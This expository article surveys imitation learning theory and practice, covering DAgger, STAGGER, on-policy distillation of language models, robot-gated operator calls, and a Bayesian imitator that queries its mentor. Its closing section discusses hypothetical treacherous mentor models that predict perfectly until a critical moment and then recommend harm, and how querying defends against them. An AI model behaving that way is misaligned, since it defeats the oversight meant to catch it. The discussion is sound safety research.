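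The argument works for any no-regret algorithm, which is why Ross and colleagues call it a reduction. It requires a class of policies that can imitate the mentor on all the collected states, including those that only bad policies reach. It also needs many iterations. When each iteration supplies only a few trajectories, the reward guarantee needs on the order of μ²H² iterations, where μ measures how much reward a mistake loses. For H = 1,000 and μ = 1, that is about a million, far more than the 15 that were enough for the kart.

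### The cost of one wrong action

Let V(s) be the mentor's expected remaining reward from state s, and let Q(s,a) be the expected remaining reward if the learner takes action a in s and the mentor makes every later choice. The recoverability parameter μ is the largest value of V(s) − Q(s,a) over all states, actions and steps.

Suppose the learner acts for the first t steps of an episode and the mentor acts for the rest. If the learner acts for one more step, the expected reward falls by at most μ times the chance that the learner disagrees with the mentor at that step. It takes H such changes to replace the mentor with the learner for the whole episode, so the total loss is at most μHε, where ε is now the learner's average disagreement rate on its own states.

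With ε = 0.01%, H = 1,000 and μ = 1, this bound is 0.1, compared with 100 for the quadratic bound. Ross and colleagues expect μ to stay small when the mentor can return to familiar states within a few steps of a mistake. But in the worst case μ is of order H, and they point out that training on the learner's own states then has no better guarantee than behaviour cloning.

For a run of 10,000 rounds, μ is 1 on the recoverable valve and 10,000 on the all-fatal one. On the graded valve with θ = 0.6, an error at zero pressure destroys the plant with probability 0.6, so μ is about 6,000. Most of a trained controller's errors would be close to θ and do far less damage, but μ doesn't reflect this because it is a worst case.

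### Cloning whole trajectories

The quadratic bound starts from an error rate per step, whereas Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed whole trajectories. Suppose the mentor is deterministic and is one of B candidate policies, and the total reward in an episode is between 0 and R. Then behaviour cloning on n recorded trajectories earns within about R log B / n of the mentor's reward, as Li and Zhang (2024) restate the result in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*. The bound depends on the episode's length only through R.

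The result depends on training with log loss, the negative log of the probability the policy gives the mentor's action. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that minimizing the sum of these losses amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution over whole trajectories.

When all the candidates are deterministic, a simpler argument gives the same bound. Suppose a candidate's actions differ from the mentor's at least once on a fraction q of the mentor's trajectories. The candidate fits all n recordings with probability (1−q)^n, which is at most e^(−qn). Therefore, with probability at least 1−δ, every candidate that fits all the recordings has q of at most (log B + log(1/δ))/n. When such a candidate performs the task, its episode matches the mentor's except with probability q, and a departure loses at most R, so its expected loss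 relative to the mentor is at most qR.

Each of the B candidates must also use the same parameters at every step. If the learner could choose a different candidate at each step, there would be B^H combinations. The logarithm would then grow from log B to H log B, and the dependence on H would return.

Foster and his co-authors also proved that no method can improve on this rate in general, even if the mentor labels the learner's own trajectories. Interaction helps in some problems, but if the methods are compared by the number of labelled trajectories they use, DAgger has no general advantage over recording more demonstrations.

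### Counting labels instead of trajectories

Labelling every state in a 1,000-step trajectory takes 1,000 labels, and the mentor may not need to supply them all. Li and Zhang therefore count labelled states. Their algorithm, STAGGER (for "state-wise DAgger"), runs the current policy for an episode, picks one of the visited states at random and asks the mentor to label only that state. It then updates the policy before the next episode. In the version they analyse, each candidate policy has a weight, and the update lowers the weights of candidates that gave the mentor's action a low probability. After N queries, the gap between the mentor's expected reward and the learner's is at most about μH log B / N.

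A learner that updates after every label can need fewer labels than one whose mentor labels a whole trajectory at once, because it can use each label to choose where to collect the next. According to Li and Zhang, the difference can be a factor of H.

Suppose H = R = 1,000, log B = 10 (about 22,000 candidate policies), and the goal is to come within 1 unit of the mentor's reward. The table leaves out constants and the terms for the probability of failure.

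| Method | μ | Labelled states | Training episodes in which the learner acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Any | 10 million, from 10,000 trajectories | 0 |
| STAGGER | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| STAGGER | 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| STAGGER | 1,000 | 10 million | 10 million |

The quadratic growth still appears in the first row when R grows in proportion to H. Cloning needs R log B trajectories of H states each, so the total number of states then grows as H².

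A query may also cost more than a recorded state, because the mentor has to judge an isolated and perhaps unfamiliar situation instead of just doing the task. If it costs C times as much, STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ. With R = 1,000 and μ = 1, queries could be worthwhile even if each cost several hundred times as much as a recorded state. If μ is also 1,000, R/μ is 1 and the advantage disappears, since Li and Zhang expect C to be at least 1.

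The experiments compared the methods on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with episodes of 1,000 steps and trained neural networks as mentors. On several robots, STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the two easier tasks, Ant and Hopper. On Walker, a query could cost about three times as much as a recorded state and still be worthwhile.

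A twofold or threefold saving is much smaller than the thousandfold difference in the table, which compares worst-case guarantees. The theory also doesn't apply to these experiments, because the robots' actions are continuous and the proof covers only discrete ones.

### Demonstrations for the cliff, queries for the slope

Many projects already have recordings when the mentor becomes available for questions. WARM-STAGGER, Li and Zhang's hybrid method, first discards every policy that contradicts a recording and then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its guarantee is roughly the better of the guarantees for learning from the recordings alone and for running STAGGER alone.

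It can do much better than either method alone, as Li and Zhang show with a driving problem. The mentor usually drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action sends the car over with no way back. Occasionally the car moves to a safe slope, where a wrong action leads to a rest area. The car can leave the rest area, but only if the policy acts correctly there.

Behaviour cloning learns the cliff edge well, but the mentor never enters the rest area, so the recordings don't show how to leave it. To avoid getting stuck there, the cloned policy has to learn the right action for nearly every state on the slope. STAGGER's early policies, by contrast, drive off the cliff almost immediately, so it collects few labels along the edge.

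The hybrid learns the edge from recordings and then needs only a few queries, mainly to learn the way out of the rest area. If the problem has S states, the hybrid's total cost is of order S + C, ignoring logarithmic factors. Cloning can still fall far short of the mentor at a cost of order HS, as can STAGGER at a cost of order HSC.

Li and Zhang simulated a variant with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and episodes of 100 steps. With 800 recorded states to start from, the hybrid needed far fewer labels than either method alone. With only 200 recorded states, it still had to explore the edge before it could reach the slope without failing.

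When a query cost the same as a recorded state, the hybrid roughly matched STAGGER on the MuJoCo robots and did better on Ant. When a query cost twice as much, a well-chosen mixture had an advantage on all four robots.

In the driving problem, μ is close to the whole return because of the cliff, so STAGGER's general guarantee is no better than cloning's. Queries are still valuable because they correct the recoverable mistakes. The learner must learn to avoid the unrecoverable ones from recordings, which therefore need to cover the dangerous states thoroughly.

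### Traps in the finished policy and in training

If one wrong action early in the episode can lead to a trap, μ is as large as the whole return. In the table, this raises STAGGER's requirement from 10,000 labels to 10 million, the same as cloning's. Cloning's requirement doesn't change, because its proof already assumes that any departure from the mentor's actions may lose the whole return.

Cloning can therefore give a guarantee about survival. Suppose the reward is 1 if the plant survives the whole run and 0 otherwise, so that R = 1. With log B = 10 and 1,000 recorded runs, the cloned controller's chance of survival is within 1.5 percentage points of the operator's, with 99% confidence, by the argument for deterministic candidates. The operator sets the valve throughout those runs, so collecting the data adds no risk. But 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each take a lot of operating time, and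 the guarantee fails if the operator's policy is not among the candidates.

A separate problem with DAgger and STAGGER is that unfinished policies choose real actions during training. The kart fell off the track repeatedly before DAgger learned to keep it on, and each time the game put it back in the middle. STAGGER gets one label per episode, so the 10,000 labels in the table require 10,000 resets and 10 million actions. Li and Zhang don't count these actions against the learner, which is reasonable in a simulator.

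Letting the mentor choose most of the actions reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Suppose any wrong valve setting is fatal, the mentor sets the valve in 90% of rounds, and the learner errs in 1% of the rounds it handles. The plant then has a 37% chance of surviving an episode of 1,000 rounds. Robotics researchers have developed rules for choosing which states to label and when the operator should take control. One form of imitation learning works without resets.

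### Language models that learn from a teacher's judgements

Developers of language models use a method much like DAgger, called on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, the mentor. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the method's motivation to DAgger. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The student writes a response, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point in it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student makes a mistake halfway through a calculation, it gets guidance on how to continue from there, which the teacher's own solution wouldn't provide.

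Standard on-policy distillation differs from DAgger in that it compares the teacher's and student's probabilities using reverse KL divergence. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) separates the choice of divergence from the choice of whose text to use. Forward KL penalizes the student for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. On text written by the student, it amounts to DAgger's supervised step with the teacher's probabilities as labels. Reverse KL penalizes the student for giving too much probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. It works more like reinforcement learning, with a reward for each token equal to the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's.

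Zhao and colleagues trained a student with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using teachers with 4 and 8 billion. For the same number of training steps, training on the student's text instead of the teacher's raised average accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, and by 3.55 points when the training responses were up to 4,096 tokens long. But teacher-written text can give better results for the same amount of computing, because the text and the probabilities computed for it can be reused.

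The choice of divergence also affected the student's accuracy. In one test with the smaller teacher, the student trained with reverse KL initially reached about 45%, compared with 40% for forward KL. After further training by reinforcement learning, the reverse-KL student fell to about 36% and the forward-KL student rose to about 45%.

By the 2024 theorem, cloning the teacher's responses is already optimal per trajectory if the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly, so the theorem doesn't predict an advantage for student-written text. Two papers from 2026 explain the advantage by dropping different assumptions of the theorem.

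Sriraman and colleagues study a student that should match a good policy but learns from a noisy teacher, which follows a different policy at each step with probability η. If η is 5%, only 0.6% of the teacher's 100-step solutions and almost none of its 1,000-step solutions are free of noisy steps. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recorded trajectories needed can grow exponentially with the task length H, roughly as (1−η)^(−H). If the student instead queries the teacher on its own text and knows how the noise works, the number needed grows only as H², and 5% noise raises it by about 11%.

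They tested this on sums of 31 numbers modulo 7, where they corrupted the teacher's steps with probability 20%, and on school mathematics problems, where they made the teacher's choice of tokens much more random. In both tests, their version of on-policy distillation did much better than cloning and standard on-policy distillation when the teacher was noisy, and about as well as both when the teacher was clean.

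In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that is too small to represent the mentor's policy but may still be able to represent Q, the quantity in the definition of μ that gives how much reward each action leads to when the mentor continues afterwards. They prove that representing Q is enough if the learner can query the mentor on its own states, but that recordings alone are not enough in general. In simulated control tasks, their method had its largest advantage when the learner's network was much smaller than the mentor's. However, the number of queries in their guarantee grows as the fifth power of the horizon, which is unrealistic for long tasks.

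The theory therefore covers parts of on-policy distillation. In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) call the current understanding of it "relatively limited". They cite experiments in which the teacher's guidance became less useful as the student's text got longer. This is a recoverability problem, because DAgger's better guarantee assumes that the mentor can recover from the learner's mistakes. A teacher that rarely makes a certain error may continue poorly after it.

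Di and colleagues also show how one bad teacher can do more damage under reverse KL than under forward KL. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one teacher gives the right answer a probability of 90% while a misleading one gives it 0.1%. If the two teachers are weighted equally, forward KL leads the student to the ordinary average, about 45%, while reverse KL leads it to a normalized geometric average, about 9%.

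DAgger needs resets, and training on text provides them because every response starts from a fresh prompt and a bad response does no lasting harm. Song and Zheng note that this changes when the student is an agent that uses tools, since its actions alter the environment in which it makes later decisions. If the agent deletes a file outside a sandbox during training, starting a new response doesn't restore it.

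## Robots that decide when to call the operator

In basic DAgger, the robot follows its own policy even when the mentor would have overruled it. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why this is a poor fit for human mentors.

People steer by watching the effects of their own actions, so they give worse labels when the robot doesn't carry out those actions. If control switches at random between the person and the robot, the controls seem to lag.

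In Kelly and colleagues' human-gated method, the robot acts until the operator sees it getting into danger. The operator then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control when they choose. Only the operator's actions during these takeovers become training labels. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles. In 5,000 samples of test driving, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once. The cloned policy also had one collision, but it left the road six times. They treat this small test as a reason for further trials.

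In a human-gated method, the operator has to watch the whole time and react fast enough. Kelly and colleagues say in a footnote that their method is unsuitable where people can't quickly recognise and respond to danger. In a robot-gated method, the robot monitors itself and calls the operator, who can do other work in the meantime.

### What triggers a call

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, the first of these methods. A second network, the safety policy, predicts without asking the mentor whether the robot's action would differ from the mentor's by more than a set limit.

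*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) added a test of how familiar the situation is. It trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measures how much their proposed actions vary. The networks should agree near the training data and disagree far from it. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) later changed when a call ends, in *LazyDAgger*, and what counts as risky, in *ThriftyDAgger*.

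| Method | Quantity monitored | The mentor takes control when | The robot regains control when |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The operator's own judgement | The operator sees danger | The operator hands it back |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted difference between the robot's action and the mentor's | The prediction exceeds a limit | The prediction falls below the same limit |
| EnsembleDAgger | Disagreement within the ensemble, and the actual difference from the mentor's action | Either exceeds its limit | Both are within their limits |
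| LazyDAgger | Predicted difference, then actual difference | The prediction exceeds an upper limit | The actual difference falls below a lower limit |
| ThriftyDAgger | Ensemble disagreement, and estimated chance of completing the task | Disagreement is unusually high or the chance of success unusually low | The actual difference and the estimated risk are both low |

In every case, the mentor's actions control the robot after the switch and also serve as labels. EnsembleDAgger saves the mentor the least effort because it compares the robot's action with the mentor's, so the mentor must supply an action even when the robot keeps control.

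The difference between a robot's action and its mentor's is an imperfect sign of danger. A robot arm can deviate a long way in empty space without harm, but a tiny deviation can ruin a grasp. The two actions can also be similar by coincidence. When Menda and colleagues trained a controller for an inverted pendulum, a gate based only on this difference let the controller act in scattered regions, often dangerous ones, where its output happened to match the mentor's.

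EnsembleDAgger treats unfamiliar states as riskier because it assumes that mentors keep away from danger. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this conflates safety with familiarity and fails at bottlenecks, where the task requires working close to failure. They also give no method for setting the limits.

Kelly and colleagues set a limit on the ensemble's disagreement by recording it at each takeover and averaging the last quarter of these values. In simulation, a policy had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in states below the limit and 7.5 when it started in states above it. The limit separates safer states from more dangerous ones, but even the lower collision rate is far from safe.

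ThriftyDAgger deals with bottlenecks by estimating the chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state. It sets its limits from a target call rate. If the target is 1%, the robot calls when its disagreement or its estimated risk is higher than in 99% of the states it has visited. This controls the operator's workload, but because the limits are relative, a robot that is in serious danger in a tenth of its states still gets limits designed for calls in about 1% of them. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Physical AI* that fewer interventions may cost less, but withholding help the robot needs can make it less safe.

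### Fewer calls can mean more work

Every call interrupts the operator, who has to stop another task, take the controls and work out what is happening. Hoque and colleagues therefore define the operator's burden as L·C + D, where C is the number of times control switches between the robot and the operator in either direction, L is the time each switch takes, measured in actions, and D is the number of actions the operator performs.

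Suppose each action takes one unit of time and each switch of control, to the operator or back to the robot, takes ten. An operator who takes over ten times for two actions each needs 220 units, 200 of them for switching. Taking over twice for ten actions each involves the same 20 actions but needs only 60 units.

SafeDAgger tends towards the first pattern. The robot regains control as soon as the predicted difference drops below the limit, so it may need help again a moment later. LazyDAgger helps prevent this by using a lower limit for ending a call than for starting one. In simulated control tasks, LazyDAgger made 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. In a simulation of smoothing fabric, it also switched less but needed more actions from the operator.

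ThriftyDAgger's results on a simulated task, threading a ring over a peg, show the trade-off more clearly. Per successful training episode, SafeDAgger made 3.9 calls and used 19.8 operator actions, while ThriftyDAgger made 0.9 calls and used 43.6 actions. By these figures, ThriftyDAgger saves the operator time only if taking over and handing back control together take longer than about eight actions. But the extra operator actions produced a better policy, which succeeded in 73 of 100 tests, compared with 24 for SafeDAgger.

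Neither count includes time spent watching. For a human-gated method, this can be most of the work.

### Three recent experiments

In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) tested human-gated correction on eight tasks, six of them with physical robots. The robots hung up a mug, inserted a peg, packed books, prepared breakfast bowls, made microwave popcorn and turned on a radio. The operator holds a pair of motorized arms that copy the robot's movements (one arm for the single-armed robot). The operator takes control by touching a grip, and their hands are already in the right position.

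For each task, operators supervised four rounds of 25 episodes, and the policy was retrained after each round. The comparison policy instead received 100 additional full demonstrations. Each policy was then tested without help in 25 runs of each physical task. Over the six physical tasks, the original policies succeeded in 28 of 150 runs, the policies given more demonstrations in 95, and the policies given corrections in 142.

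The time under operator control per episode fell by 72% between the first and fourth rounds, averaged over all eight tasks. But the operators watched throughout, and Ai and colleagues did not measure their total time. Episodes of the four household tasks with the mobile robot took about 83 seconds each, so watching 100 episodes of one task takes over two hours, however rarely the operator steps in. In a separate study on the mug task, takeovers also declined for three operators with different levels of experience.

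The corrected policies still failed in 8 of 150 runs. That is an excellent result for making popcorn, where a failure does little harm, but if each failure destroyed the robot, the robot would last about 19 runs on average.

In *CubeDAgger*, Kobayashi (2026) studied a task where handing control to the operator is itself dangerous. A four-legged robot had to scoop up three balls with a net under its body, while a person steered it using images from its camera. Early in training with EnsembleDAgger, the robot kept control and moved wrongly. To regain control, the operator had to exaggerate their commands until they differed enough from the robot's. Control then switched abruptly, the exaggerated command took effect, and the operator could not correct it in time to keep the robot from hitting walls.

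CubeDAgger replaces the switch with a continuous blend of the operator's action and ten proposals from the ensemble. The operator's action gets more weight when the ensemble is unsure or its proposals are far from that action. Kobayashi ran three trials of 30 one-minute episodes, all without a dangerous incident. The comparison with EnsembleDAgger is weak because its trial was so demanding for the operator that Kobayashi did not repeat it. After training, CubeDAgger's policies collected all three balls in 8 of 15 tests.

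This safety requires the operator to steer at every step, 30 times a second, for a total of 54,000 actions per trial. CubeDAgger makes shared control smoother, but it does not free the operator to do anything else.

The third experiment ran entirely in simulation, with a planning program as the mentor. Wang and Kantor's *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) starts from recorded takeovers and generates extra examples of how to return to the mentor's path from nearby states. It uses the policy's errors to estimate how far away those states should be, so the extra examples take no more of the mentor's time.

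In the first experiment, a jointed arm learned to reach a target in a cluttered plane. Cloning 500 demonstrations gave a success rate of 68.0%. Five rounds of human-gated correction raised it to 87.3%, and the generated examples raised it to 89.3%. These rates are averages over 100 scenes with three tests each, and the two correction methods were repeated five times.

In a more realistic simulation, a robot arm had to reach a lever inside a crowded engine compartment. Two rounds of ordinary correction left the success rate almost unchanged, at 58.1% compared with 58.0% for cloning. Most failures were collisions within the first second, which left the operator little time to take over. The generated examples raised success to 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two, with standard errors of four to five percentage points.

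### Selective queries with a guarantee

None of these experiments comes with a bound on the number of failures. The theory of selective queries provides bounds, but under assumptions that physical robots rarely meet.

*Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) reduces the problem to ordinary active learning. The learner runs its current policy in a simulator of the task to collect unlabelled states, and an active-learning algorithm selects which of them to ask the mentor about. The learner repeats this once for each of the H steps in an episode.

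Suppose the mentor's policy is deterministic and belongs to the learner's class, each episode has H steps, and each step's reward is between 0 and 1. If every repetition reaches an error rate of ε/H³, the final policy's expected reward is within ε of the mentor's. For classes where active learning needs only about log(1/error) labels, the bound for H = 1,000 and ε = 1 is about 21,000 queries, ignoring constants. The corresponding bound for learning from passively recorded states is about a million. All the mistakes during training happen in the simulator.

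*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) allows the mentor's answers to be noisy. The learner estimates how likely the mentor is to choose each action. It queries if another estimate that fits the past answers almost as well could favour a different action. The guarantee assumes that one of the functions the learner considers gives the true probabilities.

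The bounds depend on the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the mentor's likeliest and second-likeliest actions. Let T_ε be the number of rounds in which the margin is at most ε, and E the total excess error of the regression method. Let D be the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs on which each new answer can still be a surprise. For single decisions, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

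regret ≤ εT_ε + E/ε, and queries ≤ T_ε + ED/ε².

Suppose the valve operator gives the right answer 75% of the time, so the margin is always 0.5, and there are 1,000 candidate thresholds. E is then about 7, the natural logarithm of 1,000, and the regret bound is about 14 errors for a run of any length. D is about 1,000, because a slowly rising pressure can make almost every answer informative. The query bound is therefore about 28,000, which is useful for a run of a million rounds but not for one of 10,000.

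In the imitation version, the bounds also grow with the length of the episode, and each episode begins with a reset. A bound of 14 errors gives no protection on the all-fatal valve. But the proof also gives a stronger guarantee that, with high probability, the learner chooses the best action in every round without a query. If a reliable mentor took over on each query, the errors in query rounds would disappear too. Without noise, this approach is essentially the unanimity rule.

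### Missed calls

This theoretical gate checks every function that fits the data. An ensemble contains only a few of these functions, so its members can agree even when other functions that fit the data would disagree.

Suppose θ and the next pressure are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The unanimity rule always queries at such a pressure. Suppose instead that the robot uses an ensemble of five controllers whose thresholds are drawn independently at random from the same range. All five agree on a third of these pressures, and when they agree, they are wrong one time in seven. On the all-fatal valve, the first such pressure has about a 5% chance of destroying the plant. With ten controllers, the chance is about 1.5%.

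Assuming that the networks guess independently favours the ensemble. Training may lead every network to the same guess, for example a threshold halfway between the two known answers. The networks then never disagree, so the robot never calls the operator, and it is wrong at a quarter of these pressures. A limit on disagreement therefore does not limit the probability of damage unless the networks are known to disagree wherever they might be wrong. Nobody has tested whether they do in the unfamiliar states where this matters most.

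### Late calls

Even when a robot is right to call the operator, it can call too late. DAgger's guarantee in terms of μ holds if the operator takes over immediately after a wrong action. If the operator needs d steps to react, the robot may take d+1 wrong actions, and the bound on the loss rises to (d+1)μ. For a robot that receives 30 commands a second, a one-second delay raises the bound to 31μ. This may be tolerable when each error is small, but when a single action can lead into a trap, the robot has to call early enough for the operator to prevent that action.

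LazyDAgger avoids the problem by assuming that the task can pause during a handover. That is reasonable for a robot arm folding cloth, or for a valve if the plant can wait, but not for a car at speed. In the ThriftyDAgger user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots, which could wait without harm and were idle for 26 time steps on average even with the best method.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows both kinds of failure in a driving simulator. When the car in front turned suddenly, ensemble disagreement gave no warning of the safety violation that followed. Later, the disagreement triggered a call on a curve the policy could already handle.

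AIM uses the mentor's behaviour to learn when the robot should call. It trains a network to give high scores to actions that differ clearly from the mentor's and low scores to the mentor's own actions. It also passes high scores back to the states that lead up to the differing actions, so the robot can call before it makes the mistake. The robot calls when the score is in the top 5% of scores for the states it has visited.

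With 2,000 steps of mentor involvement, AIM's policy completed 82% of test drives, close to the mentor's 84%. EnsembleDAgger reached 60% and ThriftyDAgger 58%. Without the step that passes scores back in time, AIM reached only 57%. This suggests that anticipation helps, although a success rate doesn't measure how early the calls came. During training, the robot drove about three quarters of the steps without the mentor's involvement, and it could crash and start again. The mentor was itself a trained network that took over instantly, so the experiment doesn't show how much warning a person would need.

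## A Bayesian imitator that never resets

DAgger and the robot-gated methods train over many episodes, so a robot that crashes can start again. A company with only one car can't train a driving system this way, and a sales agent can't restart a relationship with a real client. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an imitation learner for such cases that learns in a single run, with no resets even during training.

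The environment may depend on the whole history in any way. The mentor may also act at random, like an operator who opens the valve 90% of the time at a certain pressure. The main assumption is again realizability, which means that the mentor's real policy is on the learner's list of candidates, called mentor models, each with a positive prior weight. The list can be countably infinite. For example, it could contain every program that computes a policy in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs.

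### One step of the algorithm

In each round, the learner does the following:

1. It updates the weights. After each query, it multiplies every model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the mentor's action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The learner's own actions don't count, because they contain no information about the mentor.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The caution parameter α is between 0 and 1, and a smaller α keeps more models.
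3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
4. It picks an action with these probabilities. If they add up to less than 1, it uses the remaining probability to query the mentor, whose action then takes effect.

Suppose the valve controller has two models of a somewhat erratic operator, and α is 0.01. At the current pressure, they give these probabilities:

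| | Weight | Open | Shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 90% | 10% |
| Model B | 0.3 | 60% | 40% |
| Lowest probability | | 60% | 10% |

Model B's weight is well above 1% of the total, so the controller keeps both models. It opens the valve with probability 60%, shuts it with probability 10% and queries the operator with probability 30%. After a query, A's weight rises to 0.78 if the operator opens the valve and falls to 0.37 if the operator shuts it.

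If A is correct and the pressure stays the same, B's weight falls below 0.01 after about 17 queries on average, spread over nearly 60 rounds. The controller then follows A alone and stops querying. But four "shut" answers in a row at the start would eliminate A instead. The controller would then follow B for the rest of the run, because with only one model left it never queries again.

When deterministic models disagree, each action has probability zero under at least one of them, so the controller always queries. With 1,000 equally weighted thresholds and α at or below 0.001, it also keeps every threshold that fits the answers. It is then the same as the enumeration algorithm, which makes no mistakes but may need 999 queries.

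### Keeping the true model and reducing queries

The example shows that the learner must not discard the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner keeps it throughout an unlimited run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. In the example, the chance of ever discarding A is at most 0.01/0.7, or about 1.4%.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true model's weight, which starts at 1/w and never rises on average. The chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is therefore at most α/w. As long as it doesn't, the true model's weight is at least α, which is enough to keep the model because the weights sum to 1.

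A learner that always queried would trivially match the mentor, so there must also be a limit on queries. Let q_t be the query probability in round t and A the number of actions. The expected sum of q_t³ over an infinite run is then at most

s = A(24/w + 12)/α³.

Because this sum is finite, the query probability tends to zero, but the total number of queries may still be infinite. For example, if q_t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the expected number of queries would be about 200 in 10,000 rounds and 2,000 in a million. In general, the expected number of queries in T rounds is at most s^(1/3)T^(2/3), which is sublinear.

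The same bound also limits how far the learner's action probabilities can differ from the mentor's. While the true model is in the kept set, the learner never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does. Summed over actions, its probabilities fall short of the mentor's by exactly q_t, so the difference shrinks as queries become rarer.

### Events that the mentor would almost never cause

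An imitator that closely matches the mentor's actions can still destroy the plant with a single action, so Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of any event that would be unlikely if the mentor acted throughout. The event can be any set of histories, such as all those in which the plant explodes within 10,000 rounds. Nobody has to define the event for the learner or notice when it is about to happen.

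This kind of guarantee doesn't depend on how bad the event is, whereas earlier work on imitation assumed a limit on the loss. Cohen and colleagues argue that people keep the probability of devastating events far below 1%. Raising the chance of such an event from one in a billion to 1% is therefore much worse than raising the chance of an ordinary mishap from 1% to 2%.

The guarantee is strongest for actions the mentor never takes. If the true model gives an action zero probability, the lowest probability is also zero, and the mentor won't take the action when queried either. On the all-fatal valve with an operator who never errs, the plant therefore survives with probability at least 1 − α/w, regardless of how long the run lasts or who picks the pressures.

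If the operator can err, the learner may make the same errors more often than the operator does. In the example, the operator shuts the valve with probability 10%. The controller shuts it on its own with probability 10%, and queries in which the operator shuts it add another 3%, for a total of 13%. In general, each round can multiply the probability of a history by at most 1 + q_t, and these factors compound, so ten rounds with a 30% query probability could make some histories about 14 times as likely.

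The proof assumes that the environment and the mentor respond to an action in the same way whether the learner or the mentor chose it. A client who treats the same email differently when a machine wrote it would violate this assumption.

The resulting bound is extremely weak. It limits the probability of a bad event within t rounds to p only if the event's probability under the mentor is below

p · exp(−(t²s/p)^(1/3)).

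Suppose there are two models with equal prior weights, two actions and 10,000 rounds, and α is 0.005. The theorem guarantees a risk of destruction of at most 1% only if the operator's own risk is below one in 10^900,000. This doesn't count the further 1% for losing the true model. Once the operator's risk is tiny, squaring it lowers the bound on the risk of destruction by only a factor of about eight.

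The weakness arises because the limit on queries holds only on average. A very rare history could involve far more queries than usual, so the factors of 1 + q_t could greatly increase its probability. The proof doesn't rule out that the bad event consists of such histories.

### A travel agency with three clients

Cohen and colleagues also tested the imitator in a small simulation of a travel agency. The mentor recommends restaurants to three demanding clients by specifying four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client, the mentor includes each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three clients and four features give 12 probabilities, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible mentor models.

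A client who leaves never comes back. Clients leave immediately if a recommendation lacks a feature they always want. They also leave if the record of recommendations becomes more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under their own.

The imitator ran 20 times with different random seeds, each time for 32,768 steps with α = 10^−14. It made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run and lost no clients. Clients asked for a recommendation in three eighths of the steps on average, so the imitator queried on about 4% of requests.

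In one run, after 1,000 steps, the kept models gave probabilities between 11% and 44% to one combination of features for the second client. The most probable model gave it 22%, but the imitator used the lowest figure, 11%.

If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem limits the sum of cubed query probabilities to about 2 × 10^50. The resulting limit on queries is lower than the number of steps only in a run of more than 2 × 10^50 steps. The imitator therefore performed far better in the experiment than the theorem guarantees, although the true model was certain to be on a short list.

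The guarantee about keeping the true model is much more useful here. It puts the chance of ever discarding that model at about five in a billion, and as long as the imitator keeps the model, it never omits a feature that a client always wants. The theory provides almost no guarantee against the other way to lose a client, and 20 runs without losing a client are still compatible with losing one in up to 14% of runs, at 95% confidence.

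### How many queries are unavoidable

Some of this gap comes from the proof. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether it can be improved. Since α must be smaller than w, the limit on queries grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w.

Even the best method can need about 1/w queries, as Paul Christiano showed in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's 2021 post about the research. Suppose there are N equally likely models and N decisions. At each decision, one model recommends a different action from all the others. At one decision, the exception is the true model, and all the others recommend a catastrophe. At the rest, the exception is wrong. The learner can't tell these cases apart, so it has to query every time.

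Christiano was concerned about models that predict the mentor perfectly until some critical moment and then recommend something harmful. Their past accuracy gives no reason to discard them. The imitator defends against them by querying the mentor as soon as the models it has kept disagree, so many such models can cause many queries.

Cohen replied that most wrong models would mispredict the mentor early on, so the first queries would eliminate them in large groups. The 2022 paper suggests starting with a block of consecutive queries for this reason. If half the remaining weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, one answer nearly doubles the true model's weight. Christiano answered that the models he was worried about would remain after these first queries.

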